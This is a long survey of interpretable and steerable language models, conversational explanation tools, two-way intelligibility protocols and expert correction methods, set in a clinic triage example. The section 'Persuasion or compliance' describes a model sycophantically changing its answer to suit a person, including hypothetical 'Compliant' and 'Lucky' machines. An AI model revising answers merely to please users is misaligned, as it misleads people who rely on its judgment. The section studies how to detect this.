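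This fits earlier findings. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and others, compared ways of controlling ordinary language models. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering did poorly compared with simply asking for the desired behaviour in a prompt. Most application developers can also use only prompts, because steering requires access to the model's internal state.

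The weakness of a prompt is that the model reads it together with everything else. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on text from Wikipedia and Reddit. If *f* is the source that the model is imitating, then

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, *f*) × p(*f* | text)

The last term depends on the text, so anyone who adds a few Reddit-style sentences can push the model towards writing like Reddit. If *f* instead reaches the model through a separate channel, the last term disappears and the added sentences no longer have this effect.

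Castillo and colleagues built such a channel into Mancelle-3B. They started with 65,536 features from a sparse autoencoder and discarded three quarters of them, mostly because they were too rare, too common or of poor quality. They reduced the rest to 844 controls by grouping and selection. During training, the model received controls that described the text to come, and learned to rely on them.

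Mancelle could be steered more strongly than Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size, and was more robust to hostile prompts. Its steering was only competitive with that of Qwen2.5-3B, a stronger model, but it was again much more robust. The clearest evidence comes from a smaller version of Mancelle, which could be steered more strongly and was more robust than a model with the same number of parameters and the same training recipe but no separate channel.

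Steering may therefore be worth the effort when people have a reason to work against the developer's instructions. Most of the clinic's patients have no such reason, so a line in the prompt would probably be enough. Developers can use Mancelle's channel to set a control for medical language, but not to find out why the model called a message routine.

### Information that leaks through a concept

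A concept score can carry more information than its label suggests, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender. The model's sums would still be correct, but someone reading them would not know that gender had affected the result.

Leakage can also undermine corrections. Suppose the chest pain score for the patient who wants heart tablets would have been 0.9 if the message hadn't mentioned a refill. The request lowered it to 0.7, which took 3.0 × 0.2 = 0.6 off the total. When the nurse sets the refill score to zero, she thinks she has removed the refill's influence, but the total remains 0.6 too low. This message still ends up in the urgent pile, but one with milder symptoms might not.

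The prediction loss encourages leakage, because any extra information in a score may help the model get the answer right. One defence is to replace the model's scores with the correct labels during training. A label of 1 for chest pain contains no information about refills, so the rest of the model can't learn to use hidden information.

Guide Labs made this replacement all the time at first, then about half the time, and stopped completely in the later stages because Steerling has no labels when people use it. In a trial with a smaller model, stopping too early reduced the match between concepts and their labels from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. In Steerling, the match stayed at about 3.8 after the replacement stopped, which is reassuring. But this rating concerns the tokens that a concept promotes, and a concept's score can vary with something it shouldn't even when it promotes the right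 tokens.

The software firm could test for leakage by collecting messages that physicians agree don't mention chest pain, then comparing the chest pain scores of messages that ask for a refill with the scores of those that don't. A consistent difference would suggest a leak, though the firm would have to repeat the test for every pair of concepts it was worried about.

### Misreading an exact explanation

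People can draw the wrong conclusion even when every label is accurate. Steerling ranks concepts by how much they add to the raw score of the token that it produced, but the probability of a token depends on how its score compares with those of the alternatives. If Steerling sorted the clinic's messages, the contributions might look like this:

| Concept | Adds to "routine" | Adds to "urgent" | Difference |
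|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correspondence | +3.0 | +3.0 | 0 |
| Refill request | +1.3 | −1.3 | 2.6 |

The model answers "routine", and the ranking puts medical correspondence first, although it has no effect on the choice between the two labels. Refill request, in second place, accounts for the whole difference. A nurse would reasonably assume that medical correspondence was the main reason. Developers could prevent this mistake by displaying the difference between two possible answers, as the simple bottleneck did with its single score for urgency.

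The agreement condition holds exactly when someone changes a concept's contribution in the final step and looks at the raw score of one token. But in the steering tests, Guide Labs changed earlier layers and let the model write 128 tokens, each of which could affect the others. No one can predict the result by adding up contributions, so Guide Labs had to run the model and read what it wrote.

Guide Labs' study with people tested the names of the concepts, not whether nurses or anyone else can use a list of contributions to predict Steerling's next answer or notice a wrong one. Hong and Roth's students became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations, but their predictions barely improved. A table of precise numbers could easily have the same effect.

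## Explanation exchange between a person and a model

A nurse who misreads a table of concept contributions may need to ask only one more question, such as what the model would have done without the refill request. Researchers have built systems that accept such questions in ordinary language. Some researchers also want the person to give predictions and reasons, so that explanations go both ways.

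### Questions that run an experiment

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system for models that make predictions from tables of data. In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher. TalkToModel answers in three steps:

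1. A language model translates the question into a small programming language. Its commands can select patients, change a value, score the importance of each feature or find a counterfactual, meaning a change that would flip the prediction. The software blocks any token that would break the language's grammar.
2. Another program runs the command on the diabetes model.
3. The system inserts the results into a prewritten template, so no language model has a chance to invent any.

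In the example, the model predicted diabetes for 53.2% of these patients, and for 69.9% once the software had added 10 to everyone's BMI.

When a user asks which features matter, TalkToModel runs SHAP and several versions of LIME and chooses between them with a test of faithfulness. It adds random noise to the *k* features that an explanation ranks highest and averages the change in the output:

fudge score = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* + noise in the top *k* features)|

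It then adds up the scores for every *k* from 1 to half the number of features and selects the explanation with the highest total. The noise is small, so this test has the same weakness as gradients.

Asking a model to explain its output is different from testing how the output changes when the input changes. If a nurse asks a clinic's model why it marked a message about an inhaler as routine, the model generates more text, which may not match the computation behind the label. A system like TalkToModel would delete the refill request from the message, run the model again and report the new label.

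That result could still answer the wrong question. The best translator that Slack and colleagues tested produced exactly the intended command for 64% to 77% of questions, depending on the dataset, but for only 24% to 51% of those whose structure was new to it. The templates restate the question ("for data with age greater than 30"), so a careful reader may notice the mistake.

Slack and colleagues had 45 healthcare workers answer ten questions about the diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a popular dashboard. With TalkToModel, they answered 86.2% of the questions and got 91.8% of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right. If we count unanswered questions as wrong, they scored about 79% with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Thirteen people trained in machine learning also did much better with TalkToModel.

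A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. The study is therefore good evidence that people can look up facts about a model more easily in conversation. It didn't test whether they could predict the model's next answer or notice a wrong one.

### Predicting a model through dialogue

*InterroLang* (2023) extends TalkToModel to text. It explains three small classifiers, which answer yes/no questions about a passage, detect offensive tweets and sort lines of dialogue by purpose. The researchers tested simulatability, meaning how well people can predict a classifier's label from explanations, with six participants. Each participant saw nine inputs without the label, received explanations one at a time in random order, and guessed the label when they felt ready.

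| Explanation | Correct guesses when used | Rated helpful | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason in words | 94.7% | 68.4% | 3.70 |
| Most important words | 91.4% | 82.9% | 3.85 |
| Most important sentences | 90.0% | 60.0% | 3.84 |
| Similar training examples | 88.5% | 61.5% | 4.00 |
| Counterfactual | 85.0% | 25.0% | 4.14 |
| Adversarial example (a small edit that makes the model wrong) | 84.0% | 56.0% | 4.00 |

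*InterroLang* concludes that people predict a model's behavior more reliably from a dialogue than from a single explanation. Its main evidence is that participants rarely stopped after one explanation. But no group was limited to a single explanation, so we don't know how well people would have done with just one. Four of the six participants had co-written the paper, and the samples were tiny. The 85% accuracy for counterfactuals, for example, could be 17 correct guesses out of 20.

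The high scores could also have other causes. Two of the classifiers had only two labels and were right 72% and 81% of the time, so a participant who always gave the correct label would have matched them about that often. The explanations were also about the same input whose label participants were guessing, so they could have given the label away. Hase and Bansal had designed their study to avoid this flaw.

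A separate language model wrote the verbal explanations, and in the basic version it read the classifier's label first. The most successful explanation may therefore have contained no information about how the classifier worked. In some cases, explanations also created false trust and led people to guess wrongly.

### Newer tools

*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface to tools that normally require programming. A user uploads a model and asks a question. A language model rewords the question, a router picks the tool whose description is most similar to it, and the same language model then explains the tool's output. For instance, the tools can show which tokens the uploaded model attends to or score its answers for bias.

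This is more flexible than TalkToModel's templates, but the language model might misdescribe a correct result. The system also makes up missing inputs. When a user asks how a model treats the word "she" without giving a sentence, the system writes one about a woman called Maria going to the library, and the result may not apply to the sentences the user cares about. Prasai and colleagues describe two example uses and report no tests with people. If the clinic's software firm has only API access to its model, it couldn't upload the model anyway.

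*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) proposes that people edit a model's reasoning as well as question it. Its workspace stores each exchange on a "Knowledge Card", with the prompt, the answer, any available reasoning, a diagram of that reasoning, the person's notes and a record of where everything came from. For example, a nurse could strike out "the pharmacy desk handles refills" from the reasoning and ask for a new answer on a separate branch, keeping the original for comparison.

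So far the prototype only displays and navigates this material, and edits that would affect the model's next answer are still only proposed. Conklin and North point out that deleting a passage may not remove its content, because later answers may repeat it. Some providers also hide the reasoning. OpenAI's interface offers summaries, while the interfaces for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash return the reasoning text. The researchers plan to compare the workspace with ordinary chat, but have no results from people yet.

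### Conversation and overreliance

Experiments with other conversational tools give reason for caution. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One group got only the advice. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a conversation with menus, a version of that conversation tailored to the features they had relied on, or a free-form conversation with an assistant based on GPT-4.

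| Interface | Final accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Menu conversation | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Tailored menu conversation | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| GPT-4 conversation | 63% | 89% | 11% |

The AI alone was right 70% of the time, so every group would have done better by accepting all its advice. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the drop in the last column was too large for that. People who talked to the GPT-4 assistant gave up nearly all their correct answers when the AI's advice contradicted them. They also spent the longest on the study, 62 minutes on average. Among the groups given explanations, they were the worst at naming the features that influenced the AI's advice.

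He and colleagues suspect that explanations make people think they understand more than they do, which would fit the jump in confidence that Hong and Roth measured. He and colleagues say in their abstract that the menu conversation improved understanding, but their test found no significant difference between it and the dashboard.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a model of hourly bicycle rentals on too little data, so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. This gave the 42 participants a better chance of outperforming it. They all saw charts of how the model used each feature. While they practised, half could ask a chatbot about the charts, and the rest had a fixed list of questions and answers.

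Later, without this help, the chatbot group's predictions were wrong by 100.7 rentals on average and the other group's by 97.9, compared with 120.6 for the model. The chatbot group found 34% of the model's weak regions and the other group 31%, while guessing would find 17%. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change the result. But their figures give a margin of error of about 13 rentals, so a chatbot could still be better than the list by about ten. Since everyone had some help, we also can't tell whether either kind was useful. People may have beaten the model just because they already knew, for example, that few people cycle in strong wind.

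### A protocol for two-way explanation

In most of these systems, the person asks questions and the software answers them. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, argued that tools for experts need two-way intelligibility, in which each side can use what the other provides. They proposed that an expert's knowledge was intelligible to the machine if the machine performs better after receiving it, and that a machine's explanation was intelligible to the expert if the expert refutes it.

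Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, developed this into a set of rules called PXP. Each side sends a prediction, an explanation and a tag. The side that starts uses the tag INIT. The other side compares the message with its own prediction and explanation, then chooses a tag for its reply:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
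|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| Predictions differ | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

When the two sides disagree about only the prediction or only the explanation, the side replying tries to learn from the message. It then sends REVISE if its new prediction and explanation both agree with the other side's, and REFUTE otherwise. Two participants could refute each other forever, so a version called PXP(*k*) limits each kind of repetition to *k* times. Baskar and colleagues prove that a PXP(*k*) session must end if both sides use the same standard for whether predictions match and explanations agree.

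The sequence of tags determines how intelligible a session was. Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, use these definitions:

- A session is one-way intelligible for a participant who sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT.
- It is two-way intelligible if this is true of both participants.
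- It is strongly intelligible for a participant whose every tag after INIT is RATIFY or REVISE.
- It is ultra-strongly intelligible for that participant if at least one of those tags is REVISE.

The last two names go back to Donald Michie, an AI researcher who in 1988 called a learning system "ultra-strong" if it could teach people to perform better. A session that is ultra-strong for the human should therefore be one in which the person learned something.

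### A session at the clinic

Suppose the clinic's model starts a session with "routine, because the patient wants a refill". The nurse thinks the message is urgent because the patient has been short of breath since last night. She disagrees with both the label and the reason, so under the original rules she has to send REJECT. The session can then no longer be two-way intelligible, and the model has no chance to learn from her reply, although this is the kind of mistake she most needs to correct.

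Mestha and colleagues avoid this by allowing REJECT only after the two sides have exchanged a minimum number of messages. The nurse instead sends REFUTE with her own label and reason. The model then answers "urgent, because the patient is short of breath", and the software tags this REVISE because the answer has changed. The nurse sends RATIFY, the model does the same, and the session ends.

This session is two-way intelligible. Its intelligibility is ultra-strong for the model, which sent only REVISE and RATIFY messages, but not even strong for the nurse, because she sent a REFUTE message.

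### Trials with X-rays and drug molecules

Mestha and colleagues tested the protocol with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the radiology trial, the model diagnosed up to five conditions from chest X-rays and wrote a report to explain each diagnosis. In the drug trials, it proposed ways to synthesise small molecules. Each condition had 20 sessions of at most ten messages, and the radiology figures are medians of five runs.

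| Sessions out of 20 | Radiology | Drugs, main trial | Drugs, chemist 1 | Drugs, chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Strong for the human | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Strong for the model | 19 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Ultra-strong for the human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strong for the model | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Between 85% and 95% of sessions were two-way intelligible, and the model revised its view in many of them, so it could evidently use written criticism. In the main drug trial, the two sides agreed within three messages in eight sessions and after some refuting and revising in another seven.

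Few people took part in these trials. A database of expert diagnoses and reports stood in for a radiologist. Because the database couldn't change, no session could be ultra-strong for the human. The paper describes the human side of the main drug trial both as a database and as a chemist who was one of the paper's authors. Only the last two columns come from trials designed to study people, and each covers one chemist.

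In every session that was strongly intelligible for the human, the model gave an answer and the human side ratified it at once. Mestha and colleagues call this a degenerate form of strong intelligibility. Chemist 1, who knew less chemistry, had 12 such sessions, and chemist 2 had seven. Mestha and colleagues attribute chemist 1's higher share of intelligible sessions to chance differences in the model's proposals. The reason could also be that someone who knows less chemistry finds less to object to. In that case, a nurse who ratifies every label without reading the messages would achieve strong intelligibility in every session.

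The tags also depend on a second language model's judgment of whether the explanations agree. In the radiology trial, that model answered a question like "Are these two reports consistent with each other?" Reports can be consistent without giving the same reasons. For example, a report that mentions only an enlarged heart doesn't contradict one that mentions only fluid around the lungs.

A REVISE tag is weaker evidence in Mestha and colleagues' procedure than in the original protocol, where it means that one side has come to agree fully with the other. In their procedure, the model gets the tag if its new prediction or explanation differs from its previous one. If the clinic's model switched from "routine, because the patient wants a refill" to "routine, because the patient takes long-term medication", it could get the tag without moving any closer to the nurse's view. A language model may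 also produce a different explanation by chance alone.

The definitions can also leave out cases where someone understood an explanation. Baskar and colleagues applied their tags to an earlier study in which a radiologist assessed a program's explanations for 30 X-rays of possible Covid patients. They counted 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and two rejections, so only the 17 ratified cases qualified as intelligible. Yet the radiologist objected to one explanation because it left out a cloudy area in the upper right lung, an omission that is hard to notice without understanding the explanation. Baskar and colleagues exclude sessions with only refutations because the tag alone doesn't show whether someone understands and disagrees or is lost.

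### Persuasion or compliance

*Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of how AI agents communicate, takes REVISE to mean that the other side's explanation was intelligible and "semantically persuasive". But a model might revise its answer after any objection. Models can be sycophantic, as the experiment by Bo and colleagues showed, and a sycophantic revision would get the same tag.

Baskar and colleagues describe a hypothetical "Compliant Machine" that changes its answer to suit the human. Its sessions are two-way intelligible by their definition. They also imagine a "Lucky Machine" that predicts correctly but gives gibberish explanations. If it keeps revising when the human objects, its sessions count as one-way intelligible for the machine, even though its explanations never improve.

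For a language model, a practical way to draw the line is to call it persuaded if its revision depended on the reason the person gave, and compliant if a bare objection would have had the same effect. The software firm could test this in several ways:

- Have the nurse object without giving a reason, or with an irrelevant one such as the patient's surname. A model that revises just as often isn't using her reasons.
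- Have her insist that a question about opening hours is urgent. A persuaded model should keep its answer.
- After the model has accepted her correction of the inhaler message, give it a refill request from a patient who feels well. If it now marks that as urgent too, it has learned to agree with her but not why she was right.

Mestha and colleagues' trials included none of these tests. The radiology trial assumed that its database was always right, so the model never faced a mistaken correction. As a safeguard, the model could revise only if its accuracy improved on a separate set of cases. This makes it less likely that the model was merely complying in that trial, though it checks only the predictions, not the reasons. The trials with the two chemists had no such check, and the researchers acknowledge that a model can then appear to find a person's response intelligible without performing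 any better.

If a person's argument changes a model's answer, the change lasts only for that session. Unless someone changes the model or its instructions, its first answer will again be "routine" when the next breathless patient asks for a refill.

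## Correcting a model with expert knowledge

A nurse can quickly overrule a model's label, but the clinic needs a correction that also works the next time a breathless patient asks for a refill. Subject experts can help make a lasting correction by criticising the model's explanations, choosing the questions it considers, writing its instructions or supplying examples for further training.

### Feedback on explanations

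In 2015 Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built a program that sorted messages by topic and let people correct its reasons. It used naive Bayes, a simple method that gives each word a weight for each topic and combines the weights of the words in a message. Users could see which words had contributed to a prediction, add or remove words, and change their weights. Kulesza and colleagues called this explanatory debugging, because the program explains its prediction to the user and the user explains the correction back to the program.

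In their experiment, people who used this program understood the classifier 52% better, by the researchers' measure, than people with a traditional system, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as quickly. The two groups differed in what they saw and what they could change, so we can't tell how much the explanations alone contributed. The method also needs a simple classifier. Naive Bayes has a weight for "refill" that a nurse could turn down, but a large language model doesn't.

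*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies in which people see an explanation and give feedback, which developers use to adjust the model's parameters, improve its training data or change how it trains. Nearly all the studies dealt with sorting texts into categories. Only two used pretrained language models such as BERT, so the evidence mostly concerns models far simpler than a chatbot. Four simulated the feedback instead of asking people.

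In a 2016 study, crowd workers looked at LIME's word scores for ten predictions and marked words that shouldn't have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier performed better on new text after each round. The workers' job was fairly easy because the dataset's misleading cues included punctuation habits that plainly have nothing to do with a message's topic. "Refill" is a harder case because it usually does indicate a routine message.

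FIND, which Lertvittayakumjorn and others developed in 2020, disables whole features of a neural network. People see a summary of the phrases that activate each feature and judge whether the feature is relevant. The developers then disconnect the irrelevant features from the output and retrain the final layer. This worked better on obvious faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on subtle ones, such as those of a model trained on reviews of one type of product and used on another. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that people can't correct a fault that doesn't appear in a general summary, while explanations of single predictions take much more effort to inspect.

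People who see a faulty reason also want to do something about it. In *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, Renner (2020) had people use a simple email classifier with or without explanations, and with or without a way to give feedback. Explanations frustrated people who couldn't respond to them. Many participants who couldn't give feedback still expected the classifier to correct its own mistakes. A nurse who sees "refill" highlighted every day may likewise assume that someone is working on the problem.

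A feedback button isn't enough if the system doesn't follow the feedback or changes something else as well. In a later experiment with software that groups documents by topic, Renner found that participants disliked slow updates most, followed by updates that didn't follow their instructions. Participants disagreed about unexpected changes, which some liked for turning up interesting information. The nurses would probably be less happy if correcting one label also moved other messages.

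### Penalising the wrong reasons

Developers can also build an expert's judgement into training. In 2017 Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a loss for this purpose, which they called "right for the right reasons". An expert marks the features that shouldn't matter in each training example. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the weights small, training then minimises

−Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *p*ₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σ_d (*A*ₙ_d × ∂/∂*x*ₙ_d Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)²

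Here *y*ₙₖ is 1 if *k* is the right answer for example *n* and 0 otherwise, and *p*ₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that answer. *x*ₙ_d is the value of feature *d*, and *A*ₙ_d is 1 if the expert marked that feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises sensitivity to the marked features.

In the simple model from the discussion of gradients, "refill" adds 8 to the evidence for "routine", and that label ends up with a probability of 0.9975. If a physician has marked "refill" as irrelevant, the derivative in the second term is 8 × (1 − 2 × 0.9975) ≈ −7.96, and its square is about 63. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.63. The first term is only 0.0025 if the message is routine, so training will mostly reduce the weight of "refill".

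The logarithms matter here because the gradient of the probability itself would be close to zero. But even with logarithms, the derivative is zero when the model gives both labels a probability of 0.5, because a rise in one logarithm cancels the fall in the other. This happens however much "refill" affects the prediction.

If "inhaler" and "tablets" nearly always accompany "refill", training can also shift the weight from "refill" to those words, and the physician then has to mark them too. If she marks every word about medicines, the model loses useful information and may send ordinary refill requests to the urgent pile.

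The physician knows that a refill request shouldn't outweigh breathlessness, but she can only mark a word as irrelevant. Even if she marked "refill" only in messages that also report symptoms, the simple model would lose the cue in every message because it has one weight for the word. A neural network could learn the distinction with enough examples. The software firm couldn't use this loss on a model it can access only through an API.

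### Questions written by an expert

It may be easier for an expert to list what matters than to mark everything that doesn't. McInerney, Young and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, had a radiologist write questions for sorting chest X-ray reports into 12 categories, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" A language model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered them for each report. The score for a question was

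score = p("yes") / (p("yes") + p("no"))

A linear model then combined the 105 scores, much as in a concept bottleneck. Nobody had to label the reports with concepts or retrain the language model. The software firm could do the same through an API that returns probabilities. Using yes/no answers instead of probabilities made the X-ray results noticeably worse.

McInerney and colleagues also tried three tasks with hospital notes. They asked mostly about the ten most common diagnosis codes and added two broader questions about chronic illness and danger to life. The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

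| Task | Answers to questions | BERT | Weighted word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of X-ray report | 0.889 | 0.991 | 0.952 |
| Death in hospital | 0.806 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Types of illness | 0.719 | 0.820 | 0.830 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.626 | 0.661 | 0.694 |

The readable model was less accurate than BERT on all four tasks. The comparison on X-ray reports favours BERT, because the reports often state the category outright and the labels came from software that looks for such statements. With few training examples, the readable models could match or beat the larger ones.

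Because the features were readable, the radiologist could investigate individual errors. In one case, the model detected oedema (fluid in the lungs), but the official label did not include it. The radiologist checked the features, reread the report and concluded that the label was wrong.

In another case, the data contradicted the radiologist's expectations. An "apical lucency" suggests air around the lung, which can make part of the lung collapse, yet the model counted it as evidence against a collapse. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who find air around the lung, a serious condition, often don't bother to report the collapse. If so, the model's weight accurately reflected what radiologists write, even though the expert was right about the medicine. Changing the weight would make the model medically more sensible but might make it worse at predicting the labels.

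### Revising the questions over several rounds

Experts may not know what to ask for until they have seen a first attempt. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose yes/no questions, answer them from clinical notes and keep those that most improved a small linear model. Clinicians and data scientists reviewed the result and changed the instructions, data or method before the next round. One team used this process to predict which children with head injuries had a brain injury.

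| Problem the team found | Change | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| – (first attempt) | – | 0.92 |
| One question was about a brain bleed, and another about whether the note mentioned a coma scale | Removed patients who already had scan results, and required questions about the patient, not the note | 0.90 |
| A normal score on the coma scale raised the predicted risk | Required each question to affect the risk in the medically expected direction | 0.90 |
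| The model did much worse at one of two hospital sites | Gave both sites equal weight | 0.91 |

The first revision lowered the AUC but surely improved the model. Doctors usually learn of a brain bleed from a scan, so the original model had partly been relying on diagnoses already in the notes. Someone who saw only the scores would have kept the original model. The last revision raised the AUC at the weaker site from 0.71 to 0.80.

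A second team used a model to predict kidney injury after surgery. The clinical team noticed that the model's questions did not cover the type of operation, and the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70 after the next revision. It rose to 0.73 when the team asked for more precise questions, but this last revision did not improve the AUC on patients from a later period (0.77 before and 0.76 after). The anaesthesiologist also suspected that patients' regular medicines mattered, but none of the ten questions in the final model is about medicines.

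Both models beat established risk scores, which had AUCs of 0.75 for brain injury and about 0.65 for kidney injury. Using a single, unrevised list of risk factors for each condition gave AUCs of 0.88 and 0.70. Those lists were made with an AI tool for medical questions instead of a clinician, so we don't know from them how well a real expert would do at the first attempt. The teams needed three or four rounds of one to two hours each.

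### How much the expert adds

Some of this work may not need an expert. In *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025) predicted whether prostate cancer would return in 147 patients. They used several methods to add features from clinical notes to a basic model.

| Source of the added features | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.691 |
| Clinicians chose them and worked through the notes by hand | 0.771 |
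| Clinicians chose them and a language model extracted them | 0.732 |
| Language models chose and extracted them | 0.761 |

The automatic system did nearly as well as the features that the clinicians and data scientists spent about a year developing. None of the 14 opaque representations of the notes improved on the basic model. But cancer returned in only 11 patients, too few to rank the methods with confidence, and opaque representations usually need more data.

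*Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction* (2026), which describes a team's entry in a healthcare prediction contest, found that features chosen with medical knowledge beat an extensive automated search. The software was good at refining a given set of features but not at deciding what kind to use. For example, a method that worked on discharge summaries failed on short daily notes, and a person had to replace it with a search for clinical keywords.

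Experts can also judge concepts that a model proposes. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024), four clinicians rated concepts for predicting whether heart failure patients would return to hospital. On a scale from 1 to 3, they gave an average of 2.5 to the concepts found by the paper's method and at most 2.1 to those from other methods. A high rating shows that a concept makes medical sense, but the model built on the method's concepts had an AUC of only 0.64.

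An expert's questions can also make a model's selections more accurate without helping it find more cases. *Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which company founders will be highly successful, as about 2% were. It shortlists founders with enough "yes" answers to questions that a language model wrote. When an investor replaced eight of the questions, the share of shortlisted founders who succeeded rose from 10.3% to 16.4%, but the share of all successful founders who were shortlisted fell from 8.0% to 6.4%.

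By these figures, the list shrank from about 120 founders, of whom 13 succeeded, to about 60, of whom 10 did. That suits an investor with little time, but a clinic would be worse off if it missed more urgent messages in exchange for a shorter pile. According to Griffin and colleagues' analysis, the rise could also be due to chance. On their combined measure, the original questions did at least as well as opaque methods, including asking the model o3 directly for a prediction.

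*Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) also reports that a readable model was competitive with opaque ones on clinical text, so the gap in *CHiLL* isn't inevitable. But even a good question doesn't help if the text doesn't answer it. In *ClinStructor* (2025), which turns clinical notes into answers to a set of questions, 40% to 50% of the answers were "N/A", depending on the model. Patients' messages are much shorter than clinical notes, so they may leave even more questions unanswered. If a patient doesn't mention chest pain, the model shouldn't treat that as proof that they have none.

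### Repairs in words

Experts can also write a correction as a sentence. In 2022 Murty, Manning and colleagues proposed natural-language patches such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". They trained a model to make two separate judgements: whether a patch applies to an input, and what the answer should be if it does. If *g* is the estimated probability that the patch applies, then

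new output = *g* × output with the patch + (1 − *g*) × original output

One to seven patches raised accuracy by about one to four points on parts of a dataset of reviews. Further training could take as many as 100 labelled examples to match a small set of patches.

The formula also helps explain how a patch written in words can go wrong. Suppose the clinic's patch is "if the patient has trouble breathing, the message is urgent". For "I have to stop halfway up the stairs", *g* should be high, but the model may not link the message to trouble breathing, so the patch fails to generalise. For "my breathing is back to normal, thanks", *g* should be low, but the model may respond to the word "breathing" and mark a routine message as urgent.

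A line in an ordinary prompt carries the same risks, and a developer has no separate *g* to inspect. The model processes the line with every message, including messages the line wasn't meant for, and a new line may conflict with an older one.

People often can't tell whether their changes to a prompt are helping. He, Naphade and Huang (2025), in *Prompting in the Dark*, asked 20 people to improve a prompt for labelling data without correct labels to check the results against. After four or more revisions, only nine had improved the accuracy of the labels. Software that revises prompts automatically also struggled when it had few correct labels.

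### Growing a test set with the prompt

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool that turns each failure into test cases. At the clinic, it would work like this:

1. The tool generates difficult messages, and the nurse marks the ones that the model labels wrongly.
2. For a refill request from a breathless patient, she gives a reason: "New symptoms matter even if the patient only asks for a refill."
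3. The tool writes three similar messages, such as one from a patient who wants more heart tablets and feels dizzy. She labels these to check whether her reason holds.
4. The tool suggests a new line for the prompt, which she can edit or reject.
5. It runs the new prompt on every message collected so far and displays the old and new answers side by side.

The last step guards against repairs that break earlier ones. A second language model grades the new answers first, and the nurse can overrule its grades. But one participant worried that people might stop thinking and leave the grading to the software.

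Lee and Kahng had 16 university students write rules for moderating online comments, once with this tool and once with a plain prompt editor, for up to ten minutes each. The students then labelled 20 real comments by their own standards. Against these labels, the model's average F1 score was 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 with the editor. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of relevant items found. The students also collected more test cases with the tool (14 compared with 8), and these exposed failures about twice as often.

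The editor lacked the generated examples, the similar cases and the suggested wording, so the study can't show which of these helped. A simulation with fixed moderation rules gives some indication. One revision raised the prompt's accuracy in judging comments from 40% to 43% without the reason and the similar cases, and to 50% with them. After eight rounds, accuracy had levelled off at about 59%.

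A growing test set also contains only the failures that someone, or the tool, has thought of, so a nurse might collect 50 messages about breathing and none about a patient who has stopped eating. Several students complained of other limits, such as having to mark borderline answers as either correct or incorrect, and one found the generated examples too similar.

### Guidelines and stored rules

A clinic with many rules can store them in a searchable collection, so that a physician can update the guideline on breathlessness without editing the prompt. But the guideline helps only if the retrieval software finds it. A search based on the inhaler message might return the page about repeat prescriptions and miss the one about breathlessness.

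Experts' corrections can also go into a collection of examples that a model retrieves from. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records. The system retrieves approved examples of how to query the table. In a test on 300 questions, it gave exactly the right answer to 62% with the full set of examples and 56% with none. Half the set was hardly better than none, so a small collection may help little at first.

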